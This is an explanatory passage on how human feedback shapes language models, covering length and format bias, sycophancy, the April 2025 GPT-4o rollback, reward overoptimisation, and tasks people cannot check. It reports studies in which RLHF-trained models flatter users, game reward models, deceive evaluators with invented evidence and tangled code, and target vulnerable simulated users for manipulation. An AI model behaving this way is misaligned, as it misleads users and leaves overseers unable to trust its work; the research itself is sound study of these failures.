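Real training stops before reaching this optimum, and real answers differ in more than length. But the amplification occurs even if the reward model matches the annotators' preferences perfectly, so it isn't caused by a shortage of data.

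### From votes to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked response length through every step of RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and three datasets. Only one dataset, WebGPT, directly records annotators' choices, which were between answers to open-ended questions. Preferences in Stack are inferred from votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD consists of better and worse answers that a model was prompted to write.

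| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, partly because the model learned little else. It predicted the annotators' choices 61.5% of the time, about 6 percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. It gave the two answers in most training pairs similar scores. When it scored one much higher, that was usually the longer answer, including in most of the pairs where the annotators had chosen the other.

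For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after RLHF within each group. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so the model had raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer answers.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

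$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets the full reward of 1. On WebGPT, the model trained with this formula beat the instruction-tuned model in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained with the real reward model won 58%. On the other two datasets, the formula did one point better than the reward model.

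Language models simulating annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight answers from the instruction-tuned model. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those of the model trained on the formula, but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the trained model had to lengthen its answers with description. A longer answer can also be more informative, so a developer who removes every preference for length will remove some preference for useful detail.

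### What length control achieves

Developers can discourage long answers during reinforcement learning or earlier, in the preference data. Singhal and colleagues tried both. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judges preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary RLHF only 45% of the time. Rescaling the rewards by their recent average and spread cut answers to 128 tokens, with a 49% win rate. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

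To balance the data, the researchers sorted pairs by the difference in length and dropped some until the longer answer won as often as it lost. The results varied greatly:

| Dataset | Length correlation | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% | No result |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% | 44% |

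On Stack, balancing worked well. The model's answers were shorter than before RLHF, and the judges liked them more. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length barely changed.

A milder change to the data added pairs in which an answer to the question asked is labeled better than a random answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation without lowering accuracy, and the trained model's answers averaged 139 tokens and had a 49% win rate. On RLCD, it made the answers longer, and the win rate fell to 44%. None of the methods worked on all three datasets.

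Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but developers still have to control length. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's preference training used a version of DPO designed to do this. Lambert also considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than a tendency to agree with the user. Checking whether a model was right to agree is harder to automate than counting tokens.

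### A confident tone hides mistakes

Annotators also judge answers by their tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models summarised news, described products and wrote how-to guides. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers.

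The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about style, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks are not a neutral standard. They also had to exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction. Still, the direction of the bias is plausible, because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a tone.

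Asking annotators about each kind of error separately may not avoid the problem. Hosking and colleagues tested this by pairing some answers with the wrong prompts. Annotators rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other ratings. The researchers think that precise instructions, examples and trained annotators could reduce this effect, but they didn't measure by how much.

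When annotators gave each answer a single overall rating, they lowered it most for refusals and much less for factual errors. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating, but this doesn't show that it raised the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in many other ways.

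### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Formatting also influences judgements. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding bias to less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong format bias. Models quickly learn to exploit such a bias during training, because adding bullet points is easier than improving their reasoning.

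It is harder to tell whether a reward model copied a preference from annotators or developed its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote them back, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

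The reward models' scores went against the majority preference in about 40% of pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 between feature and preference), while the reward models tended to score responses with those features higher (+0.36). The researchers then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, treating the labels as human judgements.

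The preference for list formatting is consistent with a shared bias. When only one of two answers in the training data was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and the human judges mostly agreed.

A reward model can acquire a bias that its annotators don't share, such as a preference for jargon. In the training data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, but people disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. In ordinary data, jargon probably appears alongside things that people do value, such as expertise, and the reward model can't separate their effects on people's choices.

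Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove these biases with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the other one. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
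| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench test stayed about the same. The method worked best where the reward models had exaggerated something that people disliked. It made results worse for lists, which people favored about as much as the reward models did, and for sycophancy, which people favored slightly more.

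Agreement with human judges is a poor measure of success for those two features, because if the judges share a bias, a reward model that stops following it will disagree with them more often. The study tested only reward models, and only on single questions in English, so it doesn't show how much a language model trained with those reward models would change.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy does more damage than wordiness because it can lead a model to confirm a user's false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned those answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

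To test whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the annotators' choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. Annotators also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

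The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated different replies to a user who believes them. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers also sometimes preferred sycophantic replies, and did so more often as the misconceptions got harder.

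Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes. But some forms of sycophancy decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose among several answers from an earlier model, keeping the one it scored highest. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or instruction tuning must have contributed.

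Shapira and colleagues' analysis suggests one way such mixed results can arise. Suppose half of a model's answers correct a false belief, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of those score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Corrections then average 1, and agreeing answers average 0.3. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\beta$ = 10), training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%. With a weak penalty ($\beta$ = 0.5), it raises the share to 85%, because it makes the few charming answers much more common. A reward model that gives truthful answers higher scores on average can therefore still produce a sycophantic policy.

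### How strong the preference is

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore separates deserved from undeserved agreement. It uses a language model to judge whether each user's claim is valid and how strongly each answer supports it. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of a human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

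The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
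| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people generally reward flattery, is too simple. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena it was stronger, and in Community Alignment it disappeared. The three projects differed in who voted, what they talked about and what the organisers asked them to judge, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered most.

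A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. When one answer in HH-RLHF was more agreeable than the other, annotators chose it 59% of the time, close to the 60% that led to a 98% habit in the example. Even deserved agreement can cause trouble, because if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement itself is good and reward it when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models on the three datasets to test it.

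### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to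 too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives results for a model trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, among other measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback that had trained it. A model that had learned to please users would do well on those measures.

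Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive test results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good.

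Users who rate a reply thumbs up or down are judging a response to their own message, often about their own plans and feelings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so the manipulation would barely show in an average over all users. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the experiments demonstrate a risk but don't estimate how common it is.

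### Reducing the reward for agreement

If people favour answers that agree with them, a developer could have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Lambert traces this idea to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led much of its early work on RLHF. It is hard to apply to conversations, because the writer needs a chosen answer immediately to continue. Lambert doesn't report how much it helps. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions, the crowd workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, but they still chose some persuasive falsehoods. Separating the roles can remove the pleasure of hearing one's own view confirmed, but the judge may still lack the knowledge to recognise a false answer.

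Sharma and colleagues found a cheaper partial remedy. They placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Selecting answers with these scores gave less sycophantic results than selecting with the ordinary scores, but left much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

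Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. If every such answer scores 0.41 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.41. Developers would need a reliable way to recognise these answers, because penalising all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right.

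Changing the data may be more practical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often the agreeing response wins, separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the comparisons so that undeserved agreement has no advantage. They have not measured the effect of doing this. Reweighting also wouldn't address causes outside the preference data. In their tests of 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training.

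## Why human feedback must be renewed during training

Human comparisons can stop being useful partway through training, even if they contain no mistakes or shared biases. Annotators compare answers from one version of the model, and reinforcement learning then changes the model until it writes answers unlike any they saw.

### How one batch wears out

Suppose a few of the answers to the moon prompt contain a simile, such as a rocket as tall as a skyscraper. Annotators usually prefer those answers, and the reward model correctly learns to score them higher. Reinforcement learning then makes similes more common, until the policy writes answers with two, and later answers with one in every sentence. Every comparison in the dataset was right, but none included an answer like this, so the reward model extends the pattern it learned and gives these answers its highest scores yet. Training therefore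 pushes the policy further in the same direction, although most people would by now find the answers tiresome.

The reward model predicts preferences less well on the optimised policy's answers than on the answers in its training data, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward-model generalisation gap. Training also pulls the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the initial model's answers mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model has seen few very good ones and its scores become less reliable as they rise. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

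Selecting answers by score improves quality less than the scores suggest, even when the answers resemble the reward model's training data. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better than average, with error accounting for the other point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that errors of this kind can't make quality fall as scores rise. When quality does fall, they mainly blame the reward model's failures on answers unlike its training data.

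### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring the fall takes far more judgements than the three researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against the smaller models, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. With PPO, the true (gold) reward followed the curve

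$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement ends. The curve peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The curve for this method was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

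The following numbers are invented to show the shape of the PPO curve. Both columns use $\alpha = 1$, and the column with the lower $\beta$ represents a reward model trained on more comparisons.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward, $\beta$ = 0.40 | True reward, $\beta$ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 2.24 |
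| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 | 1.56 |

The first curve peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and the second at about 6.4, but the reward model's own score would keep rising roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong at a distance of 12, where the first policy is hardly better than the model it started from.

In the real experiments, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, in that it could keep the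 policy from going past the peak in true reward but didn't raise the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the amount of data more closely in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, if going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 adds one point, going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds about 0.9. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the growth probably came from the variety of prompts.

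They also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of them that suit a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. When the logarithm is smaller, increasing $K$ can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. $K$ should therefore grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

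The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the answers, so it shows a limit on what one fixed batch can achieve. It doesn't show how much a developer gains by choosing new pairs based on earlier results. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a policy, so their experiments don't include the new kinds of answers that a policy learns to write.

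### Training without a separate reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the PPO formula fitted the results well. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most of the largest models peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

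A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged answer C. DPO's loss depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's. If the model initially gave A and B equal probability, the loss is the same whether it now gives them 50% each, or 1% each and the other 98% to C. With real data, the number of possible answers is so large that the comparisons fail to determine the probabilities of nearly all of them.

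Scores don't always become unreliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was a model judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not grow. But the policy was small, and the tasks had an answer key, so the standard for a correct answer stayed the same throughout training. In advice or creative writing, the policy can develop a new style, and earlier human judgements may not show whether people like it.

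### Collecting feedback in rounds

The usual remedy is to stop before the peak, have the current policy write new answers, ask people to compare them, and fit a new reward model before training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated what this might gain. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the true reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

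With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.40$, covering a distance of 8 in one round gives a reward of 1.35. Four rounds of distance 2 give about 5.8 (4 × 1.45), because each round repeats the steep early part of the curve. The formula holds only if every new reward model is as good for its round as the first was, and if the distances add up. The three researchers did not test either condition. New rounds also don't reduce the share of each gain that is due to luck.

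Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in such rounds, which Bai and colleagues describe in three stages. Crowd workers first compared answers from the initial models, then answers that early reward models had picked as the best of several, and finally answers from RLHF models that Anthropic updated about once a week. The crowd workers reported that the weekly updates improved the models significantly. The updated models also supplied more of the very good answers that had been scarce in the earlier data. To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, the researchers ran a comparison with dataset size held fixed.

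"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a test for overoptimisation that used only human comparisons. The researchers split a fixed dataset of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. The reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy scored the policy's answers higher than the other did. This test probably detects overoptimisation late, because both halves of the dataset contain answers from the same models, so the two reward models may overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

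Meta collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the chat model to generate the answers as those versions became available. The batches generally grew as more annotators joined and gained experience, and Meta added more conversations with several turns. As the model improved, annotators increasingly rated the two answers as almost equally good. Annotators probably make more mistakes on such close pairs, so a developer may need more comparisons to learn as much in a late round as in an early one. It is therefore doubtful that every round can improve the model as much as the first did.

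Renewing feedback after every change to the policy would be impractical because updating a large model is expensive, which is the reason *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives for working in large batches. Lambert accordingly uses "on-policy" loosely for preference judgements on answers from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version. Demonstrations don't have to be on-policy, because developers train the pretrained model on them directly.

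The batches also have to fit a vendor's schedule. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, which he considers relatively small, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to refine the instructions and expects to discard a larger share of those early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the developer can't easily wait, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. Some teams therefore pay for comparisons of answers from a model they have little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of comparisons probably never contribute to a finished model.

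### Matching the reward model to the policy

If a reward model works only near the answers it knows, a developer can't simply download the best one available. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested this by training the same policy, an instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests before PPO. Leaving out three deliberately bad reward models, the results were:

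| Reward model built on | Comparisons used | Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu's, sometimes with Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork's only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu's, sometimes with Skywork's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1. Yet the three Llama-based reward models did best when they were used only to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy. They could identify that policy's good answers, and their weakness appeared only when training changed the policy. This is consistent with the explanation that human comparisons become less useful as the policy changes.

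This result is less direct evidence for renewing the comparisons. The Llama-based reward models learned from the same comparisons as some of the successful ones, so old data can't explain their failure. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons, another public collection, are more relevant, because Tülu's comparisons include answers by the Tülu model itself. But Tülu's prompts were also used in PPO, and Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in prompts. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, cites it as support for on-policy data. A direct test would keep the prompts and the underlying model the same and change only which model wrote the answers.

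### What else goes out of date

Some comparisons become wrong even if the model being trained never changes. Suppose a company wants its assistant to start answering questions about medicine doses, which it used to refuse. Every old comparison that favoured refusing those questions now trains the wrong behaviour. If the developer adds new comparisons without removing the old ones, the reward model will average two contradictory rules. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends documenting rules and rubrics and keeping a version of them with each reward model. A developer who also records which version each annotator followed can discard the judgements that a new rule affects and keep the rest.

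Feedback can also become outdated when facts change. An annotator may have rightly preferred an answer that named a country's prime minister, but an election can make that answer the worse one. Users' needs change more gradually. A company's customers may once have wanted short pieces of writing but now want help with large programs, which its old prompts barely cover.

Much of the renewal can be done without annotators. The current policy writes the new answers, users supply new prompts, and software can look up facts that may have changed. Developers can also watch for signs that a reward model is becoming unreliable, such as unusually high scores that independent checks don't support. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes methods that select the most informative comparisons, so that people have fewer to judge. The adaptive reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model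 beyond Semantics* uses the policy's internal activity to adjust its scores during training. This adjustment alone can't show whether people like a kind of answer they have never judged.

New preferences are the hardest part to obtain without people. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source projects can rarely afford repeated human feedback. They instead used a preference model fitted to public datasets to evaluate each new round of answers. They report state-of-the-art results, so a fixed preference model can evidently remain useful for several rounds. But that model was also trained on judgements of older answers, and a policy trained against it for long enough can start to produce answers unlike those too.

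## Tasks whose answers people cannot reliably judge

New comparisons help only if annotators can tell which answer is better. As models take on longer and more technical tasks, their answers more often contain errors that annotators have no realistic chance of finding.

### Errors that careful people miss

Suppose a model writes a program that counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong. A careless annotator might approve it by clicking the wrong button. A careful annotator with time for only two tests might try two pairs of dates in 2023, get the right result both times, and approve it too. If the program used a library she had never seen, she might not know enough to find the error, and extra time would help less.

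Extra votes average out careless slips but not missed errors, because missed errors all favour wrong answers that look right. Shared biases, such as the one behind sycophancy, don't average out either. The difference is that the annotator here would probably change her vote if someone showed her the result for 29 February.

Suppose annotators reject every obvious error and approve everything else. Correct answers and hidden errors then earn the same reward, so RLHF leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If training removes all the obvious errors, the model's answers change like this:

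| Task | Stage | Correct | Obvious error | Hidden error | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Easier | After training | 71% | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| Harder | Before training | 5% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| Harder | After training | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The model improves on both tasks, but on the harder one four answers in five now contain an error that nobody notices. The annotators also become worse at judging the model, even though their standards haven't changed, because it no longer gives the wrong answers they used to catch. If answers with hidden errors look slightly more convincing than correct ones, training will also increase the ratio of hidden errors to correct answers.

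### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with people. The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. The researchers knew the correct answers in both tasks. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the QuALITY answers, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests.

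Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the arguments. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless workers, and they earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read at ordinary speed, so the people judging arguments could only search it for evidence.

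The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the questions and a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size for the programs. They tried three sources of reward:

- a task-specific reward model for the questions, trained on earlier human judgements of such arguments, made without time limits
- a general reward model for the questions, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena
- for programming, a reward for passing a problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program

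The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model wrote each one. The error rate in the table is the share of all answers they misjudged. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong.

| Reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
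| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Random guessing would have given a 50% error rate, and evaluators judging the questions were close to that even before RLHF. With the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50%. Some of their errors were "not sure" answers, which Wen and colleagues counted as disagreement with the model.

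The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators who judged programs also spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics. It also argued more consistently for its wrong answers, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the APPS benchmark. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the error.

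Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that those imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors harder to find.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from major bugs in this setup. During training, the code cut each QuALITY passage to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and rated the shortened one insufficient to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues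 reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the setting with the general reward model by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again. Accuracy was barely above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend partly on the older model or its prompts.

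According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out by design, since human evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the reward model's inputs, because many annotators can't read everything they would need to. It is a weaker argument for limiting the policy's inputs, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions about a text it wasn't given. The original paper also doesn't make the choice clear. An appendix table omits the passage from the inputs of both the task-specific reward model and the policy.

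Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so their work doesn't challenge the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. But it casts doubt on the size of the effect and on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models from question-answering data.

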